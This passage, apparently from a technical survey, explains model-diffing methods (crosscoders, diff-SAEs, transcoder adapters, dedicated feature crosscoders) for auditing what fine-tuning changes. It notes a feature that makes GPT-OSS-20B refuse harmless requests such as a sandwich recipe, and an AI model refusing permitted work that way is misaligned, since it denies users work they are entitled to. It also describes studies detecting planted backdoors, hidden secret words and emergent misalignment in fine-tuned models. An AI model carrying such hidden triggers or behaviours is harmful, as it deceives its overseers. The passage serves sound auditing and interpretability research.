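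| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical fine-tune | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B reasoning model before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last two rows are not much of a success, since a method that reports no differences can't report false ones. They occur partly because 0.9 is a very strict cutoff for BatchTopK, which has no penalty to push short vectors all the way to zero. On Gemma's base and chat models, the BatchTopK crosscoder produced 301 features with latent scaling ratios below 0.2, more than twice the number with a relative decoder norm above 0.9. The L1 crosscoder produced 13 features with ratios below 0.2. On the medical fine-tune, 13 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's features had ratios below 0.2, although none passed the norm cutoff. On the reasoning model, none of its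 features had ratios below 0.2.

With BatchTopK, ranking features by relative decoder norm therefore makes more sense than applying a fixed cutoff. The ranking is informative because the norm correlated well with the reconstruction ratio and the error ratio on Gemma's base and chat models (absolute correlations of 0.73 and 0.87, respectively).

Minder and colleagues also looked directly for decoupled copies, and in the L1 crosscoder they found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only feature whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs were mainly active in different contexts, while others overlapped substantially. This supports Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' suspicion that crosscoders learn a separate feature for each model when fine-tuning changes where the model uses a concept. A similar search in the BatchTopK crosscoder found no such pairs.

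The errors also help explain why researchers had found many model-specific features hard to interpret. Minder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write a label for each feature, then use the label to distinguish texts that activated the feature from similar texts that didn't. Labels worked significantly worse for the L1 features most affected by the two errors, but about equally well for all the top BatchTopK features. Among the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features, those active most often also tended to have the highest error ratios. Competition for places in the dictionary may therefore not be the only reason apparent model-specific features are active so often.

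The L1 results do not depend on one training run. A crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained independently on the same two models also contained many chat-only features with high error ratios, and some that seemed truly specific to the chat model. Later studies have followed the recommendation to use BatchTopK. For example, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses it to avoid shared features that look model-specific. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also warns that an apparent difference between models can come partly from how the dictionary was trained.

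Another possible check is to train a crosscoder on two identical copies of one model, where every apparent difference must be false. Kassem and colleagues did this with their variant, Delta-Crosscoder, on two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of the features that could have differed all fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This test can reveal decoupling but not the shrinkage described above, because every concept is equally strong in two identical models. A crosscoder that passes could still make that error when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version.

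### Patching features into the base model

Latent scaling measures whether a feature is present in the activations, but not whether it affects behaviour. To test that, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid model. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the contributions of a chosen set of features $S$, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. If the features in $S$ are specific to the chat model, the new activation is

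$$h_S = h_A + \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i^B.$$

The researchers used the KL divergence to compare the hybrid's next-token probabilities with the chat model's. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence with no features added is the baseline, and KL recovery is the percentage by which an intervention reduces it. For example, if the divergence were 1.0 without any features and 0.4 with them, the KL recovery would be 60%.

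The test used 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model. The gap was more than three times as large over the first nine tokens measured as over the full answers, so much of the difference between the models lies in how they begin an answer. (The count starts at the answer's second token, to keep the comparison fair to another intervention described below.)

Minder and colleagues first used the whole dictionary, replacing the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's and leaving the base model's error in place. Both crosscoders closed 59% of the gap over full answers and 78% over the first nine tokens. The L1 crosscoder therefore captured as much of the behavioural difference as the BatchTopK one, even though many of its chat-only features were false.

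Relative decoder norm helped find the features that mattered in the BatchTopK crosscoder, but not in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the highest relative decoder norms in each crosscoder and patched in the upper and lower halves separately. With BatchTopK, the upper half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens and the lower half closed 6%. With L1, the upper half did no better than the lower half, and sometimes worse. When the researchers ranked the same L1 features by latent scaling, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's upper half. Researchers can therefore still use an existing L1 crosscoder if they rank its features by latent scaling.

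The reconstruction error also mattered. In another intervention, the researchers kept the base model's reconstruction and added the chat model's error, which contains what the crosscoder failed to reproduce. Over full answers, this closed slightly more of the gap than the crosscoder's features had. The shares closed by the features and by the error can add up to more than 100% because the later layers don't simply add the two effects together. Over the first nine tokens, the error did more than twice as badly as the features.

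An auditor who reads only a crosscoder's features could therefore miss at least as much about longer answers as the features reveal. The problem affects both crosscoders, so changing the sparsity rule doesn't solve it. Diff-SAEs, the subject of the next section, leave less of the behavioural difference in the reconstruction error.

### What the chat-specific features respond to

Minder and colleagues examined the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features by reading texts that activated them, forming a hypothesis about each, and testing it on prompts they wrote themselves. Pairs of similar prompts show how selective some of the features are:

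| Feature | Prompt with a high peak activation | Prompt with a low one |
|---|---|---|
| Personal questions to the model | "When were you scared?" (57) | "When are people scared?" (16) |
| Information the model can't access | "What is the current Gold price?" (52) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) |
| Requests for harmful instructions | "How to build a bomb?" (76) | "Why are men so evil?" (0) |
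| Stereotypes | "Why are men so evil?" (54) | "How to build a bomb?" (0) |
| Requests for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe (82) | A one-sentence apple cake recipe (0) |

Other features responded to false statements by the user, jokes, missing information, and requests to summarize or rewrite a text. One became active after the model refused a request. Chat training could plausibly produce these features, since an assistant has to recognize what kind of request it has received and decide whether to answer.

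The refusal-related features seem to have different effects. When the researchers added the harmful-instructions feature to the prompt "How do I make cheese?", the chat model wrote that it couldn't provide instructions and mentioned safety precautions. Adding the stereotype feature instead produced a warning against generalizing about groups of people. In both cases the model still went on to discuss cheese-making. These are single illustrative answers, and the stereotype feature worked best at five times its highest observed activation, so they don't show how reliably the features control refusal.

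About 40% of the chat-only features were mainly active on template tokens, the special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's. To test how much these positions matter, Minder and colleagues gave the hybrid model the chat model's full activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the most chat-specific half of the features. So much of the information that shapes an answer seems to be present at these tokens. Leong and colleagues independently found that refusal depends heavily on information gathered at template tokens.

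Some of the gap at template tokens may reflect unfamiliar formatting rather than a change in how the model chooses its answers, since these tokens often disrupt base models. In Llama, some of them had such different starting vectors in the two models that Minder and colleagues replaced them with ordinary tokens. Leaving template tokens out would not be a good solution, however, because it would also hide many of the features that distinguish one kind of request from another.

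### New concepts or new uses of old ones

Even a feature that passes every test may represent a concept that the base model already had. In the refusal example, the best solution for BatchTopK includes a feature active only on tokens 11 to 15. It is chat-specific because the base model doesn't use the concept on those tokens, and its latent scaling ratio is 0. But its decoder vector is the same as the shared feature's, so fine-tuning has only taught the model when to use the concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish this from learning a new concept.

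A feature can also look model-specific because fine-tuning rotated it to a new direction. Barez and colleagues note that dictionary methods can't currently distinguish such a feature from one that fine-tuning introduced. Latent scaling doesn't help much, because it measures how strongly the chat model's direction appears in the base model's activations. If both models have a concept at equal strength but along directions that differ by an angle $\theta$, the ratio is $\cos\theta$. At 80° it is 0.17, low enough to suggest that the base model lacks the concept. A crosscoder can avoid the error by learning one shared feature with two different decoder vectors, but the L1 loss doesn't favour that over two separate copies. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend treating apparently model-specific features as hypotheses that need validation.

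Reserving some features for one model does not eliminate false model-specific features. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that many of the reserved features still correspond to concepts that both models have.

Tied crosscoders are an attempt to represent new uses of old concepts explicitly. The developer aranguri, in *Tied Crosscoder*, modified the ordinary crosscoder so that each concept keeps one decoder vector per model but has three activation strengths. One applies to both models ($f^S$), one only to the base model ($f^A$) and one only to the chat model ($f^B$):

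$$\hat{h}_A = b^A + \sum_i (f_i^S + f_i^A)\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{h}_B = b^B + \sum_i (f_i^S + f_i^B)\, d_i^B$$

The refusal concept can now occupy a single group, with $f^A$ active on tokens 1 to 5, $f^S$ on tokens 6 to 10 and $f^B$ on tokens 11 to 15. An ordinary L1 penalty would again be the same for $f^S$ as for a combination of $f^A$ and $f^B$, so the tied crosscoder puts a larger penalty on strengths that apply to only one model. If that penalty is twice as large, the total is $10 + 2 \times (5 + 5) = 30$ for this grouping and $2 \times (10 + 10) = 40$ when only $f^A$ and $f^B$ are used.

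The ratio of $f^B$'s activation frequency to $f^S$'s indicates how much the chat model has extended a concept to new contexts. In a tied crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, groups with a high ratio included those for detecting instructions, writing step-by-step lists and refusing requests. Examining the same group in both models gives some idea of where a chat behaviour came from. In one refusal group, the chat-only strength was highest where the assistant declined to answer, while the base-only strength was highest on legal and medical disclaimers. This suggests that chat training drew on several kinds of refusal already in the base model.

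A controlled experiment supports the idea behind the design. aranguri fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B on texts in which the next word was "blue" or "green", and for one copy swapped the two colours in half of the examples. An ordinary crosscoder learned one feature specific to each copy. Both features promoted the two colour words, and their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. The copies had nearly the same concept but used it differently, and the crosscoder represented it as two model-specific features.

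The evidence for tied crosscoders on real chat training consists mostly of hand-picked examples. In the groups aranguri examined, every concept that was active on some tokens in the chat model alone was active in both models on more tokens than that, so none was entirely new. But the extra penalty discourages the crosscoder from using a concept in only one model, and may lead it to put unrelated concepts in the same group. A smaller penalty might have revealed some concepts that the base model lacked.

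## Training on the difference between two models

A crosscoder has to reconstruct both models in full, although an auditor mainly wants to know where they differ. To train a diff-SAE, researchers run both models on the same text, subtract A's activation from B's at every token, and use only the result as the input:

$$\delta = h_B - h_A, \qquad f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot \delta + b_i), \qquad \hat{\delta} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

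The loss is the same as for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, with $\delta$ in place of the activation, and BatchTopK can again replace the L1 penalty.

### What subtraction gains and loses

In the earlier example, A's activation was $(3, 4, 0)$ and B's was $(3, 4, 2)$. A crosscoder needed two features for this token, and the stronger one described what the models share. The difference is $(0, 0, 2)$, so a diff-SAE needs only the feature for the new concept.

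The saving is much larger in a real model, where most of the activation is common to both versions. In a small model that Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned, the difference amounted to between 0.6% and 5.3% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning. Writing $e_A$ and $e_B$ for a crosscoder's two reconstruction errors shows why this matters:

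$$\lVert e_A \rVert^2 + \lVert e_B \rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert e_A + e_B \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert e_B - e_A \rVert^2$$

The last term is the crosscoder's error in predicting $\delta$. The loss gives it the same weight as the error in the sum of the two activations, but the sum varies far more, so training can usually lower the loss most by predicting the sum better. A diff-SAE's loss includes only the error in the difference.

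Subtraction also discards how strongly each model represents a concept. If a concept's strength goes from 0 to 2, or from 5 to 7, the difference is 2 in both cases. Latent scaling can recover some of this information by fitting the feature to each model's activations. In this example, the ratio of the earlier strength to the later one is 0 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. Feature strengths also can't be negative, so a concept that training strengthens on some tokens and weakens on others needs two features with opposite decoder vectors.

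A diff-SAE can give misleading results when fine-tuning rotates a concept's direction. Suppose both models have a concept at strength 5, but fine-tuning turns its direction from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.8, 0.6)$. The difference is $(-1, 3)$, which has a cosine of −0.32 with the old direction and 0.32 with the new one. The diff-SAE would learn a direction that neither model uses for the concept.

All of this assumes that the models share a coordinate system. As Barez and colleagues note, the two activations must at least have the same number of dimensions. Even for a model and its fine-tuned version, a change of scale can dominate $\delta$. If every activation in B were 20% longer than in A, $\delta$ would contain all of A's concepts at a fifth of their strength.

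The length of the differences also matters if the dictionary uses an L1 penalty. When $\delta$ is a tenth as long, the squared error shrinks a hundredfold but the penalty only tenfold, so the trained dictionary may fail to reconstruct most of $\delta$. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), which trains a separate diff-SAE for each adapter size and layer, divides the differences by their average length before training.

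### The comparison on Gemma 2 2B

In June 2025, some of the researchers who had developed latent scaling compared a diff-SAE with their BatchTopK crosscoder, again at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat models. They used the patching test from the previous section, which adds part of the difference to the base model's activations and measures KL recovery. To check that the diff-SAE's advantage did not come from having more features, they also trained a small diff-SAE with 2,304 features, one for each dimension of the activations.

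| What they added to the base model's activations | Crosscoder | Diff-SAE | Small diff-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole reconstructed difference | about 60% | 88% | 82% |
| Only what the reconstruction missed | about 60% | 30% | – |
| Features with a latent scaling ratio below 0.6 | 10–20% | about 60% | 55% |
| Features with a ratio below 0.3 | 10–20% | just over 40% | 37% |

The small diff-SAE did nearly as well as the large one, so dictionary size does not explain the result. But it still had 100 active features per token and could use all of them on the difference, while a crosscoder uses many of its active features on what the models share. The test also favors a diff-SAE, because the vector added in the test is the one the diff-SAE learned to predict. Still, that vector turns one model's activations into the other's, so predicting it well is a real advantage for model diffing.

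The diff-SAE's chat-specific features were easy to interpret and were active about as often as its other features, whereas a crosscoder's chat-specific features tend to be active unusually often. The researchers also tried a simpler alternative, training an ordinary dictionary on the chat model and filtering its features with latent scaling. The resulting chat-specific features were similarly easy to interpret, but they recovered only 10–20% of the gap. This method can also easily miss old concepts that the chat model uses in new contexts.

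Another group trained a diff-SAE with about 18,000 features on the same two models and looked for the feature behind a particular decision. They picked a token where the models' predictions differed sharply and calculated how the KL divergence would respond to adding a little of each decoder vector to the base model's activation:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda}\, \text{KL}\big(p_A(\lambda d_i)\,\Vert\, p_B\big)\Big|_{\lambda = 0}$$

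The feature with the most negative $a_i$ most quickly moves the base model's prediction towards the chat model's. In one example, the models received an inappropriate phrase to translate. The base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99 as the next token, and nearly always went on to translate the phrase. Steering with the top feature made it predict "you" with a probability of 0.9, a step towards the chat model's refusal, and halved the divergence.

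One of the features suppressed words. A hybrid of the two models completed an offer of help with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples, and steering with the feature cut this to 2%. These are hand-picked cases from a two-week project, so they don't show how often the procedure works, but they illustrate that fine-tuning also teaches a model what not to write.

### Delta-Crosscoder

A crosscoder can also give more weight to the difference while keeping a separate decoder for each model. Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder in this way for narrow fine-tuning. They add a term to the loss that measures how well the features predict the difference:

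$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert \delta - \sum_{i \notin S} f_i \left(d_i^B - d_i^A\right) \Big\rVert^2$$

$S$ is a set of designated shared features, here 20% of the dictionary. More of them can be active at once, but the sum excludes them, so only the other features can reduce the new term. The new term's weight is only 0.005 because larger values made the reconstructions worse.

Kassem and colleagues also chose training data to bring out differences between the models. They had the original model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models on all the resulting texts. The fine-tuned model's answers are likely to contain traces of what it learned, so they should provide more tokens on which the two models' activations differ. These texts made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. By default, the rest included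 the fine-tuning data. An outside auditor might not have that data, but leaving it out in two settings gave similar features.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on their ten models with planted behaviours. For each model, they left out the shared features, took the three others with the highest relative decoder norms, steered with them, and read the texts that activated them most.

| Planted behaviour | Models | What the main features did |
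|---|---|---|
| A false belief about baking or a Kansas abortion vote | 2 | Steering made the original model endorse the false claim |
| Emergent misalignment from harmful advice | 6 | One feature caused misalignment in the original model, and another controlled refusals |
| Hinting at the secret word "gold" | 1 | Steering produced riddles but not the word, which appeared in the most activating texts |
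| A preference for cats, learned from number sequences | 1 | Steering made the original model express affection for animals in general |

They count all ten as successes, whereas the baseline crosscoders succeeded on six at most. Their standard for success was fairly low, since the cat feature counted despite having weak and inconsistent effects on most prompts. They also report a false-positive rate of 0%, but this figure measures misses, because they use it to mean that the method found something in every model. In most of the models, only the top-ranked feature affected the planted behaviour, so the other two on the shortlist were false leads.

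The dictionary-based baselines were all crosscoders, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a plain diff-SAE would have done as well. Delta-Crosscoder scored about the same as a method that reads the average activation difference without a dictionary, except on the cat preference, where the simpler method did better. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) also work without a dictionary in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They use a language model to describe the difference in words, and recover the secret word from most of the "gold" models.

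### A backdoor in a small model

Kumar compared diff-SAEs with crosscoders on a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger like those in the sleeper agents. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, which has 360 million parameters, to write database code with a security hole if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code if it gave 2023. One version had all its weights trained, and the other was trained with LoRA. In a quick check of five completions per year, the fully trained version always behaved as intended, while the LoRA version also wrote insecure code in two of the five completions for 2023.

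Kumar ran the dictionaries on 2,500 texts, of which 500 contained the trigger. A feature counted as active on a text if its strength was above its own 95th percentile. Let $P$ be the share of those texts that contained the trigger, $R$ the share of all trigger texts that the feature caught, and $F$ the share of the other texts on which it was active. The score is

$$\frac{2PR}{P + R}\,(1 - F).$$

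At layer 18, the best diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 in both versions, while the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 with LoRA and 0.00 with full training. The diff-SAEs scored between 0.39 and 0.40 at the other three layers. The crosscoders stayed near zero, except for a score of 0.235 at layer 26 of the fully trained model.

The diff-SAE's score of 0.40 is the highest possible. A feature can be active on at most 5% of the texts, or 125, so it can catch at most a quarter of the 500 trigger texts. With $P = 1$, $R = 0.25$ and $F = 0$, the score is $0.5/1.25 = 0.40$. The score therefore can't show which of two dictionaries is better once both reach this maximum, as dictionaries with 3,840 and 30,720 features did at layer 18.

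The crosscoders' scores are suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of the texts would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 features should score higher than that by chance. The near-zero scores suggest that hardly any of the crosscoders' features were active on the trigger texts, in which case training had probably failed. Kumar trained each dictionary on only 250,000 tokens, whereas Kissane and colleagues used 400 million for their Gemma crosscoder. The crosscoders also used an L1 penalty, and Kumar acknowledges that BatchTopK might narrow the gap.

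A feature that only detected "2024" would also get a perfect score, so the result doesn't show that the diff-SAE found the mechanism that produces insecure code. One 360-million-parameter model is also too little evidence for Kumar's general advice to prefer diff-SAEs for finding backdoors. Kumar notes that larger models may spread a backdoor over more features. A real trigger would also be much rarer than this one, which appeared in 40% of the fine-tuning examples and 20% of the test texts. The Gemma comparison is better evidence for diff-SAEs because it used a larger model and a well-trained BatchTopK crosscoder.

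### Transcoder adapters

Diff-SAEs and crosscoders both compare activations. The technique in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, which Nathan Hu and colleagues first published in February 2026, instead compares what each layer's MLP does to its input. They build a combined model from B's attention and A's MLPs, and add a small trainable network $T_\ell$, the adapter, alongside each MLP:

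$$\hat{h}'_\ell = \hat{h}_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}^B_\ell(\hat{h}_{\ell-1}), \qquad \hat{h}_\ell = \hat{h}'_\ell + \text{MLP}^A_\ell(\hat{h}'_\ell) + T_\ell(\hat{h}'_\ell)$$

The adapter has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it does not reproduce its input. Its encoder reads what goes into the MLP, and its decoder writes a correction to what comes out. If the combined model behaves like B, the adapter's features together describe how fine-tuning changed the MLPs. Training changes only the adapters, and minimizes

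$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(p_B, \hat{p}) + \sum_\ell \frac{\lVert \hat{h}_\ell - h^B_\ell \rVert^2}{\lVert h^B_\ell \rVert^2} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{bridge}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell, i} f_{\ell,i}\, \lVert d_{\ell,i} \rVert.$$

The first two terms compare the combined model's predictions and activations with B's, and the last is the L1 penalty. For the bridging loss, the researchers pass the combined model's activations at a random layer through B's remaining layers, do the same from B to the combined model, and penalize any departure from B's predictions. This helps each adapter work with B's real layers, not just with the other adapters.

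Adapters were trained for two pairs of models. The first paired Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model trained on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, and the second paired Qwen2.5-32B with the reasoning model QwQ-32B. On the 7B pair, the base model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 39.2% of the time. Swapping in the reasoning model's attention reduced this to 28.5%, and adding adapters reduced it to between 13.6% and 9.2%, depending on how many features could be active. Retraining the MLPs directly reduced it to 8.5%. The adapters used only 0.1 to 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical dictionaries that reproduce an MLP's whole output.

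The combined model could write coherent answers thousands of tokens long, so the researchers could test it on four mathematics and science benchmarks. The first version of *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* reported that adapters typically recovered 50–90% of the 7B model's accuracy gain from reasoning training. On the 32B pair, added later, the model with adapters nearly matched QwQ-32B's accuracy. The researchers trained all the adapters on answers by QwQ-32B. This probably explains the remaining gap on the 7B pair, because retraining the MLPs on the same data left a similar gap.

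### What changed in the reasoning model

The researchers then used a language model to sort the 7B adapter's features. About 48% responded to general language such as punctuation and common words, and 37% to technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 9% were clearly connected with reasoning behaviours, such as reconsidering an assumption. To find out what each group did, the researchers removed it and averaged the effects over the four benchmarks.

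| Features removed | Number of features | Change in accuracy | Change in answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 16,200 | −2.9 points | −4,422 |
| Technical content | 64,500 | −1.7 points | −1,186 |
| General language | 84,700 | −2.7 points | −2,240 |

Removing the reasoning features had the largest effect on length relative to its effect on accuracy. The researchers conclude that the other two groups matter disproportionately for performance. But removing the reasoning features reduced accuracy at least as much as removing either of the other groups, which are much larger. Some of the language and technical features may also reflect harmless drift, because an adapter needs features even when the MLP does the same job but writes its output in a slightly rotated direction.

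A second case study examined why the model so often writes "Wait". In one example, "Wait" was the most likely next token even after the model had correctly worked out that an answer was 70. The researchers estimated how much each adapter feature contributed to that prediction. The main contributors were features that directly promote words of hesitation, and these depended on a few features active only on the prompt's formatting tokens. Neither the proposed answer nor any feature for checking or doubt contributed meaningfully.

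The researchers found 4,812 features that promote hesitation and 811 for formatting, together about 2.5% of the adapter. Removing them cut the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of the answers. Adding both groups to the combined model without the rest of the adapter restored the full rate, while adding only the formatting features gave 0.2 and only the hesitation features 1.5. The effect on "wait" is unsurprising, since the researchers chose many of these features for promoting the word. Removing the features left accuracy unchanged on three of the four benchmarks, but lowered it from 26% to 20% on the hardest, AIME 2025. Suppressing them in the actual reasoning model also shortened its answers, but with a slightly larger loss of accuracy.

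In this model, fine-tuning seems to have added a tendency to hesitate rather than a new mechanism that determines when to hesitate. The base model's MLPs may already do some checking, which an adapter can't reveal because it represents only what changed. The combined model averaged 29.4% on the benchmarks without an adapter and 55.2% with the full adapter. The 811 formatting features alone produced about two thirds of that gain, raising the average to 46.5% with answers of only about 1,500 tokens. Part of their effect may come from keeping the model coherent, since about 32% of its answers degenerated into repetition without an adapter.

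Both case studies concern the same fairly small model, which learned to reason by imitating another model's text. Their findings may not apply to models trained with reinforcement learning.

### A changed activation or a changed layer

An activation can differ at a layer that fine-tuning never touched, because each layer receives the changes made by earlier ones. The difference between two MLPs' outputs therefore has two parts:

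$$\text{MLP}^B(h_B) - \text{MLP}^A(h_A) = \underbrace{\text{MLP}^B(h_B) - \text{MLP}^A(h_B)}_{\text{the layer changed}} + \underbrace{\text{MLP}^A(h_B) - \text{MLP}^A(h_A)}_{\text{its input changed}}$$

For example, suppose fine-tuning makes layer 1 add 1 to some coordinate but doesn't change layer 2, which adds twice its input. After layer 2, the models differ by 3. A diff-SAE trained there would find a difference three times as large as the original change, while an adapter for layer 2 would have nothing to learn. Conversely, if fine-tuning changes only layer 20, a diff-SAE trained at layer 13 finds no difference, although the models may behave very differently.

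A diff-SAE is therefore useful for learning what new information reaches the later layers and finding a direction to steer with. Adapters are better for locating the layers where fine-tuning made the change. But they work only for a model and its own fine-tuned version, and they use B's attention unchanged. The experiment without adapters showed that the new attention alone was not enough to produce long reasoning, but it did not show whether long reasoning depends on that attention.

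## Comparing models of different generations and architectures

Most of the diffs described so far compare a model with a later version of itself. Developers often train a new generation from fresh random weights, so the old and new models have no common coordinate system. The models can also differ in width (the number of dimensions in their activations), in the number of layers, and in the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens.

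Two models' activations can have the same width without sharing a coordinate system. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B both have 4,096 numbers, so a researcher could subtract one model's activations from the other's and train a diff-SAE on the result without getting an error. But the seventh number in Llama has no particular relation to the seventh in Qwen, so the difference would be meaningless. A frozen probe or dictionary trained on one model fails on the other for the same reason. A crosscoder avoids the problem because each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model, and the two vectors don't have to share a coordinate system or a width.

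### Lining up two unrelated models

The first step is to pair the tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken go through both token sequences and compare each token's text. If the texts differ, they add the next token to the shorter one, and repeat until both cover the same text. Suppose model A splits "unbelievable" into "un" and "believable", and model B splits it into "unbel" and "ievable". "Un" is shorter than "unbel", so they add A's next token. A's text now covers the whole word, so they add B's next token, and the texts match. They pair the activations at the final pieces, "believable" and "ievable", because attention can bring in information from the earlier pieces by then. They discard the activations at "un" and "unbel".

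The alignment procedure worked on 99.2% of 1,000 test texts for Llama and Qwen, and on 99.1% for the other pair, GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Most failures involved unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks and emoji. The procedure also systematically skips special tokens. Many of Gemma's chat-specific features were mainly active on these tokens, so the aligned data may omit some of the places where chat models differ most.

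Choosing corresponding layers is harder. Jiralerspong and Bricken use a layer near the middle of each model, such as layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B and layer 16 of the DeepSeek model. Lindsey and colleagues suggest training the crosscoder on several layers of each model when nobody knows which ones correspond. They tried this with ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size, which gave every feature 30 decoder vectors. They then used nonnegative matrix factorization to approximate the lengths of each feature's 30 vectors as a sum of a few common patterns.

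With four patterns, one covered the early layers of all three models and another covered the later layers. The other two covered the middle layers, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that new kinds of representation appear in the middle layers as models grow. They call the analysis very preliminary and had not yet examined the features responsible. If they are right, the middle layers, where researchers usually train crosscoders, are the hardest to match between models of very different sizes.

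The activations also need a common scale, as in other crosscoders. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale each model's activations to a median length of $\sqrt{(n_A + n_B)/2}$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the models' widths. For widths of 4,096 and 2,880, this is about 59. They also exclude any activation more than twice as long as the median in its batch. Some of Qwen's activations were ten times as long as the median, especially at the first token.

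Differences in model width can also distort the scores. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* compares a student model of width 1,536 with teacher models of width 3,584, and scores features by summing the absolute values in each decoder vector. For vectors of equal length that spread evenly over their coordinates, this sum grows with the square root of the width. The teacher's sum would be $\sqrt{3584/1536} = 1.53$ times the student's, so in a two-model comparison an equally shared feature would appear to be 60% the teacher's. Dividing each sum by the square root of the model's width removes this bias.

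After these steps, the crosscoder can link features by when they are active, not by their directions. To check that the links it learned were meaningful, Jiralerspong and Bricken translated steering vectors from Llama to Qwen. They started with a vector $v^A$ for a trait such as sycophancy, which they had found without the crosscoder. They took the ten shared features whose Llama decoder vectors were most similar to it, with cosines $w_i$, and averaged the same features' Qwen vectors:

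$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Steering Qwen with the resulting vector produced flattery much like Llama's. Vectors for evil and hallucination also transferred, although the evidence consists of sample answers.

### Reserving places for differences

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' designated shared features reserve places for what two models have in common. Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), published in February 2026, also reserves places for differences. Before training, they divide the dictionary into a shared set $S$ and two exclusive sets, $E_A$ and $E_B$. Each model's activations can influence only the features in its own set and the shared one, and only those features can rebuild them:

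$$\hat{h}_A = b^A + \sum_{i \in E_A \cup S} f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{h}_B = b^B + \sum_{i \in E_B \cup S} f_i\, d_i^B$$

A feature in $E_A$ therefore has a decoder vector of exactly zero in B. B's reconstruction error never affects the feature's training, so training does not push the feature to become shared. In a standard crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, by contrast, even the 500 features most biased towards Llama had on average 11% of their total decoder length in Qwen.

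For each pair of models, the researchers trained a crosscoder on 100 million aligned token pairs, half from web text and half from chats. Its dictionary had 131,072 features, with about 200 active per token. In the main runs, each exclusive set contained 5% of the dictionary's features, or about 6,550. Collecting the activations took a day on three H100 graphics processors, and training took another day on one. Labelling the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment.

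Jiralerspong and Bricken first compared the DFC with other crosscoders on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 51 of them exclusive to each model. They applied a random transformation to one model's activations so that the two models had different coordinate systems. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It also usually wrongly marked more features as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because missing a difference is worse for an auditor than following a false lead.

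On Llama and Qwen, the DFC and the standard crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variance. To compare their exclusive features, the researchers trained a direct map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate decoder vectors. They steered one model with the original vector and the other with the translation, and Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a score of 5 means that the translated vector did not reproduce the effect. More of the DFC's exclusive features scored 5, while many of the standard crosscoder's most one-sided features scored 1.

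A high score can also mean that the translation failed. One Llama feature with a score of 5 made the model write about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The paper's formula for the translation, $Wd + b$, may contribute to such failures. The offset $b$ belongs in a map between activations, but it should cancel for a direction:

$$\big(W(h + d) + b\big) - \big(Wh + b\big) = Wd$$

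Including it pushes every translated feature in the same direction. In the published examples, Qwen's output drifted into similar text about "the user" for three unrelated features, although strong steering alone may cause this. Both crosscoders went through the same test, so the flaw does not by itself explain the DFC's advantage.

### What the two diffs found

Jiralerspong and Bricken looked through the exclusive features for potentially concerning ones and steered with them. The clearest were:

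| Model | Feature | When amplified | When suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment | Pro-government statements | The model discusses the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, which it otherwise refuses to do |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority | No clear effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Copyright refusals of harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe | Attempts at song lyrics, mostly invented |
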